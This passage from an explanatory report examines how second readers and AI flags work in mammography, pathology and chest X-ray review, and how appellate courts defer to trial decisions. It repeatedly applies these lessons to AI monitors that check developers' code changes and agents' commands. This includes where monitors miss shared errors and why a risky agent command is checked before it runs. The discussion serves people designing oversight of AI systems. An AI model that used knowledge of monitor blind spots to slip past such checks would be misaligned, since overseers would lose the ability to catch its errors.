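In the last group, the arbitrators checked the area the AI marked and were right to see no cancer there. Calling these women back might have led to the real tumour by luck, but a clear scan of the wrong area might also have falsely reassured them. The pattern was similar for all the cancers that the original screening missed. The AI flagged 27% of the interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. A monitor that correctly flags a program as faulty but identifies the wrong line creates the same problem, because a developer who checks that line will find nothing wrong and may merge the change.

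The 24 women whose only mark was correct are the strongest evidence that the arbitrators dismissed good flags. In the 20 cases with additional marks, the false marks may have made the correct one less convincing. The dismissed cancer cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Earlier mammograms probably also played a part. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm, and the arbitrators reported that the earlier images changed their decision in about two-thirds of those cases. If a shadow looks the same as it did three years ago, a radiologist will usually judge it harmless. Such evidence is normally a good reason to dismiss a flag, and it presumably helped the arbitrators dismiss many of the 2,307 false alarms. But it may also have led them to dismiss some slow-growing cancers.

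The experts who located the cancers knew where they had later appeared, so some of the cancers may have been impossible to recognise at the time of screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who also had this knowledge reviewed 46 interval cancers and judged that 19 had shown no sign at screening. A different AI system had marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in 11.

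By the end of the London study, 15 of the 21 arbitrators who answered a survey "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it unreliable when earlier images existed, and twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications, small specks of calcium that are often harmless. Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should take earlier images into account, name the type of abnormality, make fewer false marks and show its confidence in each mark. The system already calculated a score for each mark but didn't display it, so the arbitrators couldn't tell a mark that barely reached the cut-off from one far above it.

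They also raise the possibility of skipping arbitration and sending women straight to further tests when the AI is very confident, in which case the flag would override the panel. That would make sense for scores at which the AI is right often enough to justify a call-back. A programme could find those scores by checking old flags, including the dismissed ones, against later diagnoses. A software team could do something similar by tracing each serious incident back to the change that caused it and checking whether someone had dismissed a flag on that change.

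### How many more cases the panel has to read

The two London centres had different rules for arbitration, and the AI added far more work at one than at the other.

| | Arbitrations with two people | Arbitrations with a person and AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1, disagreements only | 891 | 2,158 | 142% |
| Centre 2, every flagged case | 2,558 | 3,125 | 22% |

The first centre arbitrated few cases before because its two human readers usually agreed, perhaps partly because they weren't independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested the same AI at five British services, notes that only one of the five kept its readers from seeing each other's opinions. An AI that reads every case without knowing the first reader's opinion will expose disagreements that are hidden when the second reader can see that opinion.

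The extra arbitrations use up some of the time the AI saves. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. On that assumption, the 1,267 added arbitrations at the first centre take as long as 6,335 readings, more than a quarter of the 23,019 readings the AI replaced. At the second centre, the 567 added arbitrations use up about an eighth of the saving. Both centres would still need two people to read the 8.7% of cases the AI could not handle.

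These estimates leave out the difficulty of the work. More than nine in ten of the women whose cases went to the arbitrators in the study did not have cancer. A team that sends every disagreement between a monitor and an engineer to a senior colleague should likewise count that colleague's hours before claiming that the monitor saves time.

### Adding an AI reader to two radiologists

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the AI as an extra reader, which should catch more cancers but saves no reading time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist flagged it, or if the AI gave it the highest of ten risk scores, the case went to a meeting of the two readers and a programme director,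 who could see the AI's marks.

The AI increased the number of cases at the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, call-backs from 689 to 838, and cancers found from 105 to 115. So the 861 flags that only the AI raised led to 149 more call-backs and the discovery of 10 more cancers. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar or larger gain of 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women in Hungary, and *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* found 11 extra cancers among 10,889 women in Scotland.

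The experience was very different at Derby and Burton, one of 14 NHS sites in an evaluation of AI readers. An AI system read the mammograms for 9,547 cases in the background while two people read them as usual. According to *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, human readers then reviewed the 1,135 cases that only the AI had flagged. They called back one woman, and her tests were normal.

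| Flags raised only by the AI | Flags | Called back | Cancers found | Cancers per call-back | Cancers per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 7% | 1.2% |
| Derby and Burton | 1,135 | 1 (0.1%) | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The Swedish and German panels found almost the same number of cancers per flag, although the German panel called back nearly four times as large a share of the women. Two panels that differed in strictness would produce this result if they received flags of similar quality. The systems and the populations differed, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it is another reason not to judge an AI reader by the number of cancers found per call-back.

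Some of the 1,135 women in the Derby and Burton evaluation may have had cancer. The reviewers only looked at the images again, and nobody has reported how many of the women were diagnosed later. In the London study, about 0.8% of the women whose original screening found no cancer were diagnosed within 39 months. At that rate, even 1,135 women picked at random would include about nine who were diagnosed by the next screening. The evaluation therefore shows that experienced readers saw nothing worth pursuing in the AI's flags, but not whether they were right every time.

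The flags may also have been weaker. The AI at Derby and Burton flagged 13.6% of the women, compared with 8% in the German study and 5.5% in ScreenTrustCAD. The unit's own readers flag 5% to 5.5% before discussion, so adding the AI's flags would have roughly tripled the number of cases to discuss. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* reports the radiologists' concern that this would lead to unnecessary call-backs, especially where less experienced readers run the discussion. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, concludes that the effect of AI on call-backs seems to depend on the cut-off and the arbitration method rather than on the algorithm.

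All these systems also missed cancers that people found. The AI missed 8 of 91 at Derby and Burton and 13 of 115 in the German study. Smith, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen-Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, counted 18 misses out of 79 at another NHS service and found no pattern that would help radiologists know where to be careful.

The type of cancer matters as well as the number. In the German study, all nine of the invasive cancers that only the AI found were slow-growing, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may do a woman less good than finding an aggressive one, so finding the ten extra cancers probably does less good than finding ten average ones. But these numbers are too small to show that the AI is worse than a radiologist at finding aggressive cancers.

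Lehnen and colleagues also found no cancers among the cases with the highest risk score that the AI had flagged only for calcifications with a relatively low score for the marked area. This fits the London arbitrators' complaint about a different system. The German unit could stop sending such flags to its meeting and instead discuss cases just below the cut-off, where the AI had marked five more cancers as suspicious masses. The meeting would have had more AI flags to discuss (1,759 instead of 1,223), but the AI would have caught 107 of the 115 cancers instead of 102.

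### Using AI to guide radiologists instead of giving it a vote

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which the AI had no separate vote. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score before anyone read it. One radiologist read the mammograms with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to consider. The panel therefore never had to decide what to do when the AI flagged a mammogram that every radiologist had cleared.

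*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading and followed them for two years.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
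| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is much higher in MASAI than in the London study, mainly because MASAI doesn't count cancers found at the next screening as misses. The AI arrangement caught more cancers without raising more false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%, and parts of Sweden have adopted it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

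In its summary, the university emphasises that the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Interval cancers are the most important outcome because they are the ones screening failed to catch in time, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's designers had decided beforehand to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that condition. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, although these numbers were small too.

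MASAI can't show that guiding radiologists works better than giving the AI a vote and arbitrating disagreements, because it did not compare the two. It does show that people who make the final decision can use what an AI detects, at least when they see it while they are still forming an opinion. A software team could borrow the design by using a monitor's score to choose which changes get two human reviewers and which get one. The team would have to test the marks and the scores separately to learn which helped, because MASAI introduced both at once.

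## Raising a flag only after the first judgement

The radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's score while they were still deciding. Several hospitals have instead tried having a radiologist or pathologist record a verdict unaided while the monitor examines the same case in the background. Software compares the two verdicts and raises a flag only if they conflict, usually because the monitor has found a problem in a case the person passed.

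When a person judges a case before seeing the monitor's flag, the flag can't influence her first verdict. She and the monitor may still make the same mistake because the case is hard, but she can't have copied the mistake from the monitor. The team also has a record of her first verdict, so it can count how often she changed her mind after seeing a flag.

The other advantage is that nobody spends time on a flag about a problem the person has already reported. The time saved can be small, though. In the worked example of 100,000 commands, the monitor flags 2,093. An engineer who reads every command first and sees only the flags that conflict with her judgement would still see 1,917 of them. The other 176 match her judgement, and 43% of those are right. Only 1.0% of the flags she sees are right, compared with 4.5% of all the monitor's flags. A flag shown only on conflict therefore deserves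 less trust than the monitor's overall precision suggests.

### How often a second pathologist changes a diagnosis

Pathologists have checked one another's diagnoses for decades, which gives a baseline for what a second read can find. Raab's *Reducing AP Errors* summarises the studies an expert panel collected for a 2015 guideline. The second pathologist disagreed with the first in a median of 18.3% of cases across 116 studies, and the median rate of major disagreement was 5.9% across 78 studies.

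The rate varies greatly with the cases and with the definition of a major disagreement. According to *Diagnostic discrepancies in mandatory slide review*, earlier studies found that second opinions led to clinically major changes for 0.6% to 5.8% of patients. In *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, cancer specialists agreed that the difference between the two diagnoses affected treatment in 10 of 93 randomly chosen referrals (11%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 5% to 19%.

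These figures count disagreements, and the second pathologist isn't always right. At the Indian cancer hospital described in *Impact of review of histopathology specimens at a tertiary oncology hospital*, a third pathologist confirmed every major change.

### Alerts on biopsies that a pathologist has already diagnosed

Few laboratories can have a second pathologist read every slide, but a monitor can read them all and flag cases for another look. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at Maccabi Healthcare Services in Israel. Between March 2020 and June 2021, the system read 5,954 breast biopsies after a pathologist had diagnosed them.

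The system could raise two types of alert. It raised an invasive cancer alert when it found signs of invasive cancer in a case the pathologist had called benign, DCIS or atypia. This happened in 272 benign cases and in 81 cases of DCIS or atypia, roughly a third of all the DCIS and atypia cases. It raised an in situ alert when it found signs of DCIS or atypia in a case the pathologist had called benign, which happened 237 times.

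When pathologists reviewed the alerts, 75% required no change to the diagnosis. The most common causes of these alerts were dead tissue and benign growths that resemble cancer. The other 25% led the pathologists to order more sections or stains. Sandbank and colleagues say that several alerts exposed missed cancers, and describe four amended reports without giving a total. The number of alerts reviewed for each amended report could therefore range from about four, if every order for more sections or stains led to an amendment, to about 150, if the four described were the only amendments.

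Two of the four amendments changed a diagnosis of DCIS to invasive cancer. One was for a woman of 30 whose tumour tested positive for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The other two changed a benign diagnosis to atypia, the category on which pathologists agree least, so another pathologist might have preferred the original diagnosis.

In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) asked pathologists at two English hospitals to lock in their diagnosis of each prostate biopsy before seeing the AI's result. If the two differed by more than a set amount, a second pathologist, who knew the first one's opinion, helped settle the diagnosis. This process changed the diagnosis or grade in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%). Five of the changes (1.3% of cases) could have affected treatment.

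Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the grade, which runs from 1 to 5 and describes how aggressive a cancer looks. In the published list of cases, the final grade matched the AI's in only 9 of the 19. In two of the others, the first pathologist had chosen grade 3 and the AI grade 4, but the final grade was 2. A flag can therefore prompt a correction even when the monitor's answer is wrong. A software team that counts a flag as false whenever the developer rejects the suggested fix will wrongly dismiss flags like these.

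It is harder to say how much of this the AI contributed. The second pathologist reviewed 158 cases, and 21 of them (13%) changed. That is below the 18.3% median disagreement in Raab's summary, where no AI chose the cases, although the two figures use different definitions and cover different diseases. To measure what the flags added, the hospitals would have needed to send the second pathologist some unflagged cases as well.

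The study also shows that a monitor can influence the first judgement even when its result is hidden. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious spot, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing that the AI would read the slide next, the pathologist recorded the case as benign and waited to see whether the AI would mark the spot. It did, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. Browning and colleagues suspect that other pathologists may have become more cautious to avoid having the AI contradict them. At one hospital, pathologists put 9.2% of cases in an uncertain category when they had to record a judgement before seeing the AI's result, compared with 3.9% once they could consult the AI freely.

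### A filter between the software and the hospital

Hospitals can also have someone else check the flags before their own staff see them. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 25,104 past chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One program looked for abnormalities in the image, and another extracted the findings from the radiologist's written report. The software flagged a case when the image seemed to contain something important that the report didn't mention.

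The software flagged 5,289 cases, or 21.1%. Some of these conflicts arose because it misread the report. When a radiologist wrote "known extensive disease" without listing each abnormality, the software could treat the unlisted abnormalities as missed. In a random sample of 529 flagged reports, 94 contained such vague wording. A monitor that compares its findings on a code change with a developer's review comments could likewise misread the comments and flag a conflict that doesn't exist.

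A radiologist employed by the software's maker then reviewed all 5,289 flags and sent 47 to the hospitals' own radiologists, who confirmed 35 as important missed findings. Most were lung nodules, and six were cases of air trapped around a lung.

| Stage | Cases | Share that the hospitals confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 5,289 | 0.7% |
| Passed on by the outside radiologist | 47 | 74% |

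The outside radiologist provided nearly all of the precision that makes this monitor look excellent to the hospitals, which see three correct flags out of every four. The radiologist spent less than five hours on the work, or about three seconds per case.

Nobody rechecked the 5,242 flags that the outside radiologist rejected. If just 0.7% of them were right, the filter discarded as many important findings as the hospitals confirmed. Three seconds is enough to reject an obvious false alarm but perhaps not to recognise a faint nodule. The outside radiologist also could not see patients' earlier images, and Topff and colleagues say this may have made some missed findings harder to detect.

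Other research gives some reason to suspect that real findings were lost. Topff and colleagues cite a study of 4,208 X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, in which about one AI flag in seven pointed to a relevant missed abnormality, compared with one in 150 in their own study. They attribute their low number of missed findings to defining relevance more strictly and including all reports, not only normal ones. That may fully explain the difference, but nobody can rule out that the filter was too strict without checking the rejected flags.

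For such a check, another radiologist with access to the earlier images could read a random sample of about 450 rejected cases, which would take only seven and a half hours at a minute per case. If none contained an important finding, the hospitals could be 95% confident that the filter had lost no more than about 35 important findings in total. A software team that uses a second AI system to remove weak flags can check a sample of the removed flags in the same way.

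### Flags on mammograms that radiologists had passed

In the Scottish GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI's flag appeared later than in the other studies, and only if double reading and any arbitration had ended in a decision not to call the woman back. Two or three senior readers then looked at the images again, with the suspicious areas outlined.

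They reviewed 1,345 flags, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers. Most reviews were short.

| Time spent on the review | Flags | Called back | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Even if every timed review took the longest time in its row, the panel would have spent only about 18 hours in total, or 100 minutes for each cancer it found. The flags' low precision was therefore tolerable, because a senior reader can usually dismiss a bad one at a glance. More than half of the dismissals were made because an earlier mammogram looked much the same. A developer often has no such shortcut, since checking whether two processes can collide may mean tracing the code through several files.

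Four of the 11 women with cancer had already been through arbitration. In each of these cases, at least one of the first two readers had suspected a problem, but the arbitrator had decided against a call-back. The AI's flag gave the panel a second chance to act on that suspicion.

A stricter cut-off would have made the reviews more efficient, with 896 flags leading to 45 call-backs and 10 detected cancers. The other 449 flags led to 10 more call-backs and one more detected cancer.

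In Germany, a much more selective system raises its flags while the radiologist is still looking at the images. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) call it a safety net in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If a radiologist marks a mammogram as normal but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, an alert shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist can then accept or reject the alert.

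| Stage, among 260,739 women | Women |
|---|---|
| The AI's score was high enough to trigger an alert | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had passed the mammogram and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The programme called the woman back | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

Here the conflict rule removed 44% of the flags, because radiologists had already marked those mammograms as suspicious. The radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts they saw, while the GEMINI panel called back only 4% of the women whose flags it reviewed. Accepting an alert is a smaller step than calling a woman back, since it only sends the case to a discussion among radiologists. But 24% of the alerts shown still ended in a call-back.

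Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the AI. That probably overstates the AI's contribution, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram, often without the AI, and may have caught some of them. It is also not known how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, though the researchers plan to examine this in follow-up.

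The radiologists' first judgement was also less independent than it was in GEMINI. The German software labelled 59% of the mammograms in this group "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms that had neither a label nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among the mammograms labelled "normal", but the study can't show how many cancers the label led them to miss. A team that wants an independent first judgement has to hide the monitor's all-clears as well as its warnings.

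### Flags reviewed for each problem found

The number of flags that someone has to read for each real problem varies enormously.

| System | Flags reviewed | Problems found | Flags per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies, Sandbank and colleagues | About 590 | 4 to 150 | 4 to 150 |
| Chest X-rays, Topff and colleagues | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| Mammograms, GEMINI | 1,345 | 11 | 122 |
| Mammograms, Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 204 | 11 |

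The problems aren't equivalent, because tissue tests confirmed the cancers in both mammography studies, while the X-ray findings and the amended biopsy reports rest on the judgement of radiologists and pathologists. None of the studies followed up the dismissed flags, so all of them may have undercounted the real problems.

GEMINI's readers still reviewed far more flags for each extra cancer they found than the German radiologists did. For every 1,000 women, GEMINI's readers reviewed 124 flags and found 1.0 extra cancers, while the German radiologists saw about 9 alerts and found 0.8. The main reason is probably the cut-off, since GEMINI's AI flagged 14.6% of all mammograms and the German safety net only 1.5%. A German radiologist could also see an alert after only one person had passed the mammogram, when more cancers remained to be found than after the two or three readings in GEMINI.

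A narrow task also helps. Topff and colleagues' own system looked for several kinds of abnormality, but they mention another that looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans, a more detailed type of image. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended 34 of those reports, so they reviewed about 1.5 flags for each correction. A software team could likewise start by checking for one well-defined fault, such as deleted files that have no backup, and add others only when it knows how many false alarms checking for them produces.

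### The cost of a late correction

A flag raised only after the first judgement may come too late. The College of American Pathologists' guideline *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) recommends finishing second reviews before a diagnosis becomes final. If a review finds an error after that, the patient may already have started the wrong treatment or read the wrong result online. The corrected report may go to a surgeon who has already handed the patient to another doctor, and the wrong diagnosis may stay in the record and spread to other documents.

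Holding back every diagnosis for a second review has drawbacks. In the guideline's methods supplement, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that reviews add work and can delay reports, and that people under time pressure may review superficially. The German alert largely avoids these problems because it appears during the same reading session. The X-ray software compares the image with a report the radiologist has already signed, so its usefulness for something as urgent as trapped air depends on how quickly people review the flags.

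A code change can usually wait for both the engineer's and the monitor's verdicts before it is merged. But if an agent's command could do permanent damage, the monitor has to finish checking the command before it runs, even if the engineer has already approved it.

In GEMINI, the extra reviews also increased readings by 6% and call-backs by 11.3%. To recover that time, the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI whenever it and the first reader both passed a woman. Total readings would have fallen by 31% with one person reviewing each conflict flag, or by 19% with three, and the programme would still have found all 117 cancers. But a simulation can't show whether first readers would have been more or less careful if they knew no colleague would read after them.

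### Errors that never raise a flag

If the first reader and the monitor both miss a problem, they don't disagree, so no flag appears. The more errors the two share, the more problems go unflagged, and language models often share errors.

The person and the monitor can also detect the same thing while the person misjudges its importance. Topff and colleagues point out that their software would not flag a nodule that the radiologist had mentioned but wrongly called benign, because the report and the image would both contain a nodule. Similarly, a monitor that only checks whether a developer has commented on a risky line will not flag the line if the comment is wrong.

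Shared errors can raise a monitor's measured accuracy. Sandbank and colleagues report that their system caught 98% of invasive cancers in routine use, but they treated the pathologists' final reports as correct. If the pathologist and the AI both missed a cancer, the case counted as a correct negative for the AI.

The only way to find such errors is to examine some cases where everyone agreed. A team could ask an experienced engineer to review a random sample of changes that both the developer and the monitor had passed, without telling the engineer about those verdicts. If faults are rare, the sample has to be large. With one missed fault in every 200 such changes, a sample of 100 would contain no missed faults about 60% of the time.

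## How much appellate courts defer to the first decision

Appellate courts, unlike hospitals, have fixed rules for how wrong a first decision must look before they change it. These rules, called standards of review, vary with the kind of question. In the US federal system, one judge runs the trial, sometimes with a jury, and the loser can appeal to a panel of three judges.

### Law, fact and discretion

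Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, or *de novo*. In *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), a student sued the college for dismissing her from its nursing programme, and the appeal court deferred to the trial judge's reading of Rhode Island contract law. The Supreme Court told the appeal court to reach its own view, because on such questions "no form of appellate deference is acceptable". Appeal judges can read the same statutes and earlier cases as the trial judge, and three of them can discuss the answer. Their ruling also binds the trial judges below them, which keeps the law the same across courtrooms.

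Findings of fact get much more protection. Under the clear error standard, set out in *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1948), appeal judges may reverse a finding only if they have a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". The Supreme Court applied this standard in a 1985 case against Bessemer City, North Carolina, which had hired a man instead of a woman to run its recreation programme. The trial judge found sex discrimination, the appeal court read the evidence differently and reversed, and the Supreme Court restored the original finding. It reasoned that trial judges have more practice at finding facts, and that repeating their work would use a lot of court resources and add little accuracy. Trial judges also see how witnesses behave, and the Court noted in a later case that "nervousness cannot be shown from a cold transcript".

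Trial judges also make many judgement calls about evidence and procedure, which appeal judges reverse only for abuse of discretion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals he had handled at work. The trial judge excluded his expert witnesses, and the Supreme Court criticised the appeal court for reviewing that ruling too strictly. The trial judge has less of an information advantage in such rulings, because an appeal court can usually read everything relevant to them. Anderson (2012), in *Law, Fact, and Discretion in the Federal Courts*, gives a different reason for deference. These rulings depend on so many details of the individual case that close review would rarely produce a rule useful in later cases.

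Some people doubt that judges can apply such fine distinctions. Storm's *The Standard of Review Does Matter* quotes Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge, who argued that judges distinguish only between deferring and not deferring, depending on how much confidence they have in the first decision-maker. Courts also disagree about what to do when the trial judge heard no witnesses and relied only on documents. Illinois appeal judges usually decide the facts afresh in these cases, because they can read the documents just as well as the trial judge, but federal appeal judges still defer.

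### Deference as a probability

A standard of review sets a threshold for reversing the first decision. The second decider reverses only if the probability that the decision was wrong, given everything they know, is above that threshold. For a question of law, the threshold is about 50%, since appeal judges reverse whenever they think the trial judge was more likely wrong than right. For a finding of fact, it is higher, although courts don't put a number on it. By the formula for the action threshold, 80% makes sense if reversing a sound decision is four times as bad as leaving a faulty one in place.

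Appeal judges can also have reason to defer because the trial judge's finding is itself evidence, even if the threshold t stays the same. Suppose three appeal judges read a transcript and think there is a 70% chance that a witness lied, but the trial judge, who watched her testify, believed her. Suppose he correctly identifies 80% of lies and 80% of honest testimony by watching witnesses, and his errors are unrelated to anything in the transcript. His belief in her then divides the odds of a lie by four, from 7 to 3 down to 7 to 12, or about 37%. The appeal judges should uphold his finding even with a threshold of 50%. If watching witnesses made him right only 55% of the time, the chance of a lie would still be about 66%, and they would need some other reason to defer.

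Appellate courts also defer because a second trial takes time and people need to know when a dispute is over. Storm quotes Justice Brandeis's view that it is usually more important for a rule to be settled than for it to be "settled right". A team that tells its engineers to respect a monitor's flags should know why it wants them to. Deference based on the monitor having better evidence depends on the monitor's accuracy, but deference meant to save time can make sense even when the engineer is slightly more accurate.

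The formula fits discretionary rulings less neatly. The trial judge may choose anything within a range of acceptable options, so an appeal judge can be certain that she would have ruled differently and still uphold the ruling. For these rulings, p has to mean the probability that the choice was outside that range.

### Harmless errors, closed records and written reasons

Appeal courts don't always reverse a decision, even when they are certain the trial judge made an error. If a judge wrongly admits a letter, but three witnesses gave the same information, the appeal court will normally call the error harmless and let the result stand. *The Meaning, Measure, and Misuse of Standards of Review* (Peters, 2009) describes the trial court's decision as final unless the error was harmful. A reviewer therefore has to estimate both the chance that the judge made an error and the chance that such an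 error changed the result. If these are 90% and 20%, there is an 18% chance that an error changed the result.

The record is also closed to new evidence, so a party can't hold back witnesses or documents for a second attempt. But it also means an appellate court usually can't use a fact nobody raised at the trial to correct the decision, however important the fact is.

Judges normally have to explain their decisions. A federal judge who decides a case without a jury must set out the facts and legal conclusions separately, so that the appeal court can find the step that went wrong without redoing the whole decision. Federal appeal judges also gave reasons in about 95% of the 24,318 appeals they decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website.

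### Why the loser starts the appeal

Instead of funding appeals, a legal system could spend the money on better trials, or let higher courts choose which decisions to re-examine. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals have an advantage over both, because losing parties often know whether the decision was wrong. If mainly those with good grounds appeal, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing few cases.

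Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the higher court reverses 80% of the wrong decisions it hears and 10% of the right ones. Winning an appeal is worth $10,000 to the loser, and bringing one costs $3,000. Losers who should have won will appeal, because they can expect $8,000 on average, while the other losers won't, because they can expect only $1,000, which is less than the cost. The court therefore hears only the 100 wrong decisions and corrects 80 of them.

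If appeals cost nothing, all 1,000 losers appeal. The court still corrects 80 wrong decisions, but it also reverses 90 right ones, leaving 110 errors instead of 100. An appeal process that everybody uses can therefore be worse than none, unless the second decider is very accurate.

In *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Edward Schwartz questioned Shavell's assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at the trial. If only people with good grounds appeal, the judges could treat the appeal itself as evidence of an error. But if they reversed more often for that reason, people with weak cases would start to appeal too, and an appeal would no longer be good evidence of an error. Shavell defended the assumption in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996).

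The prospect of an appeal may also improve the first decision. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, points out that judges who expect a higher court to reverse a bad decision have a reason not to make it, and if they don't, nobody has to pay for an appeal. But judges could also take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

### Whether the standard changes the result

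Anderson tested whether standards of review matter in practice, using a sample of federal appeals from 1985 to 2000. He recorded which deferential standards each decision mentioned and treated decisions that mentioned none as fresh review.

| Standard mentioned | Cases | Upheld | Partly reversed | Fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (fresh review) | 3,903 | 58% | 10% | 31% |
| Clear error | 643 | 62% | 17% | 22% |
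| Abuse of discretion | 1,027 | 62% | 19% | 20% |
| Both | 372 | 58% | 27% | 14% |

Courts fully reversed 31% of decisions under fresh review and between 14% and 22% under the deferential standards. But they upheld about the same share under every standard, because partial reversals made up the difference under the deferential ones. This pattern may have little to do with deference, since a long case with many disputed rulings is more likely both to involve a deferential standard and to end in a split result.

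Anderson also estimated each judge's politics from the views of the president or senators behind the appointment. He found no sign that judges chose a standard of review to get the result they wanted. Panels were more likely to reverse trial judges whose politics differed from their own under clear error review, but less likely to reverse them under abuse of discretion. His explanation is that appeal judges can't fully check what a trial judge saw, so they rely partly on how much they trust that judge. Developers who can't check the evidence behind a monitor's flag may similarly judge it by the reputation of the company that made the monitor.

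In a smaller comparison, the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog found that the federal appeal court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee was nearly 20% more likely to reverse under fresh review than under deferential standards. But the blog adds that in studies of state courts in Texas and California, significant changes in the standard often had no effect on reversal rates. Peters, who drew on more than 8,000 cases from those two states, describes judges who mislabel the standard, recite it without applying it, or ignore a change to it. Storm, by contrast, studied Illinois appeal courts and presents the results as evidence of judicial self-restraint.

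A before-and-after comparison has one advantage over Anderson's method, because it looks at the same kind of question under two standards. Trial judges may get questions of law wrong more or less often than questions of fact, which could explain some of the gap in his table. But an unchanged reversal rate doesn't prove that a new standard had no effect. Suppose 200 people appeal one year and 40 win. The court then becomes more deferential. The next year another 200 people consider appealing, lawyers advise half of them against it, and 20 of the remaining 100 win. The reversal rate is 20% in both years, although the court reverses half as many decisions in the second.

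### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

Appellate courts reversed 7.9% of the decisions they reviewed in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts. The rate was 7.5% in criminal cases and 11.5% in civil cases between private parties. These figures are much lower than Anderson's, partly because U.S. Courts counts partial reversals as decisions upheld.

One court accounts for a large part of the national reversal rate in criminal cases. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed 153 of 176 criminal decisions, or 86.9%, and without those decisions the national rate would be about 5.4%. The most likely explanation is that President Trump pardoned people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol while many of their appeals were pending there. If so, most of these reversals did not result from mistakes by trial judges.

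The Supreme Court reversed 74.6% of the decisions it ruled on in its 2024 term, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*. The justices choose most of their cases and tend to pick ones that are difficult or that they think a lower court misjudged, so this rate doesn't show how often lower courts are wrong overall.

Deference can also depend on who made the first decision. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (Sen, 2015) found that appeal courts reversed Black federal trial judges up to 10 percentage points more often than white ones, even after accounting for experience, education, professional ratings and the make-up of the panel. Unless Black judges made more errors for some reason these measures miss, reversal rates depend on the reviewers as well as on the judges' errors.

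Selection is even clearer in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run mostly for people over 65, often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

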